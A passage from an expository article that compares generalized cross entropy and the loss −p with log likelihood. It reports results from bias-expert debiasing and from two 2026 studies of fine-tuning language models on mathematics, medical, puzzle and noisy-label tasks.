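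Jeon and colleagues credit this idea to Zhang and Sabuncu and to Nam and colleagues. But GCE computes the weight from the model being trained, and its effect is far stronger at q = 0.7. For the sentence task, Jeon and colleagues set α to 0.2, so an example with a confidence of 0.01 keeps 40% of its weight, compared with 4% under GCE. For a fact-checking task, they set α to 0.01, so the same confidence keeps 95% of the weight.

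The bias experts raised accuracy on HANS, a test of whether models rely on shared words, from 62.4% to 72.6%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 71.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 84.5% to 82.7%. On a test with deceptive paraphrases, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, but accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell from 91.0% to 86.8%.

### The same formula for fine-tuning language models

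A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To fine-tune a pretrained model, developers train it to give a high probability to each next token in example answers. Each of these tokens therefore acts as a label, and the standard loss is cross entropy, which this literature calls negative log likelihood.

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace the negative log likelihood, −log p, with (1 − p^α)/α, which is GCE with α in place of q. They don't cite Zhang and Sabuncu, and they also try values of α above 1. At α = 1 the loss is 1 − p, which they write as −p because the constant has no effect on training. Unlike in LfF, the loss trains the model that people will use, so any tendency to favor outputs that already have high probability ends up in that model.

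They found that which loss works better depends on how good the model already is at the task. They measured this by the average probability that the model assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

| Task | Model | Average probability beforehand | Score with −log p | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
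| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In the puzzles, the model must read words drawn with keyboard characters, which it had probably never seen in pretraining. It therefore assigns low probabilities to the targets, and the loss −p gives almost no gradient there. MAE has the same problem with untrained image classifiers. On mathematics, the model starts with target probabilities near 0.8, and the problem mostly disappears.

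Varying α showed the same pattern. On mathematics, accuracy rose until α was about 1 and was stable from there up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at the smallest value tested, 0.1, and fell quickly as α approached 1. Log likelihood also did better on low-resource languages such as Wolof and Zulu, where LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% with it and 11.5% without it.

In a test of general instruction-following, Li and colleagues used the same data for models of three sizes. The −p version's answers won 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The learning rate and batch size also changed with the model, so size may not be the only cause of the increase.

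On mathematics, most of the harm from training with −log p seems to come from improbable tokens. Keeping −log p but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.7% to 38.2%, slightly more than −p did. This resembles truncated GCE, which also ignores improbable labels.

Label noise is part of the explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on science questions that both could already answer with over 80% accuracy:

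| Model | Clean labels: −log p | Clean labels: −p | Noisy labels: −log p | Noisy labels: −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0% | 93.4% | 27.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | 86.2% | 27.2% | 85.0% |

Log likelihood gave better results with clean labels, although both models were strong at the task. With noisy labels, it did little better than guessing among four answers. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small but don't give a rate, and the drop is surprisingly large for a small amount of noise.

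Their theory is consistent with this. Under simplifying assumptions, it compares how fast the two losses reduce errors at the very start of training. For strong models, the proof that −p is faster requires a large enough share of the training tokens to be wrong. So −p may work better for strong models mainly because the low probabilities they assign are a good guide to which tokens to ignore. Ignoring such tokens is close to the original purpose of GCE.

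Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found another limit. They trained models on solutions to mathematics problems, using solutions of three lengths that averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The short solutions came from the same collection Li and colleagues used. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first with −log p and then with −p.

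| Model | Short solutions | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% / 37.4% | 42.8% / 44.1% | 45.6% / 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% / 43.0% | 47.5% / 48.4% | 56.1% / 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% / 33.9% | 39.2% / 39.6% | 46.4% / 17.0% |

−p did much better than log likelihood on short solutions, only slightly better on medium ones, and worse on long ones. Each model did best with long solutions and log likelihood. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, so tuning the settings separately for each loss might narrow some of the gaps.

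They attribute this to the many turning points in long solutions, where the writer doubts a step or tries another approach. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are hard to predict there, so the model learns little from −p about when to use them. If so, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, because an improbable token can be either noise or the part most worth learning.

As further evidence, Yu and colleagues note that two models trained on long solutions wrote much longer answers with −p than with log likelihood, as if they had not learned when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 29,000 tokens with −p and 14,000 with log likelihood. But the two Qwen3 models also lost accuracy with −p, even though their answers were shorter, so failing to stop cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy.

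Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer lowered average accuracy by only about one point across four models, whether the loss was −log p or −p. Most tokens in such a solution may still be reasonable, so a wrong solution differs from a wrong image label.

Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured accuracy but not reliance on spurious patterns, so it is still untested whether fine-tuning with the loss −p strengthens a language model's shortcuts the way GCE strengthens an image classifier's.
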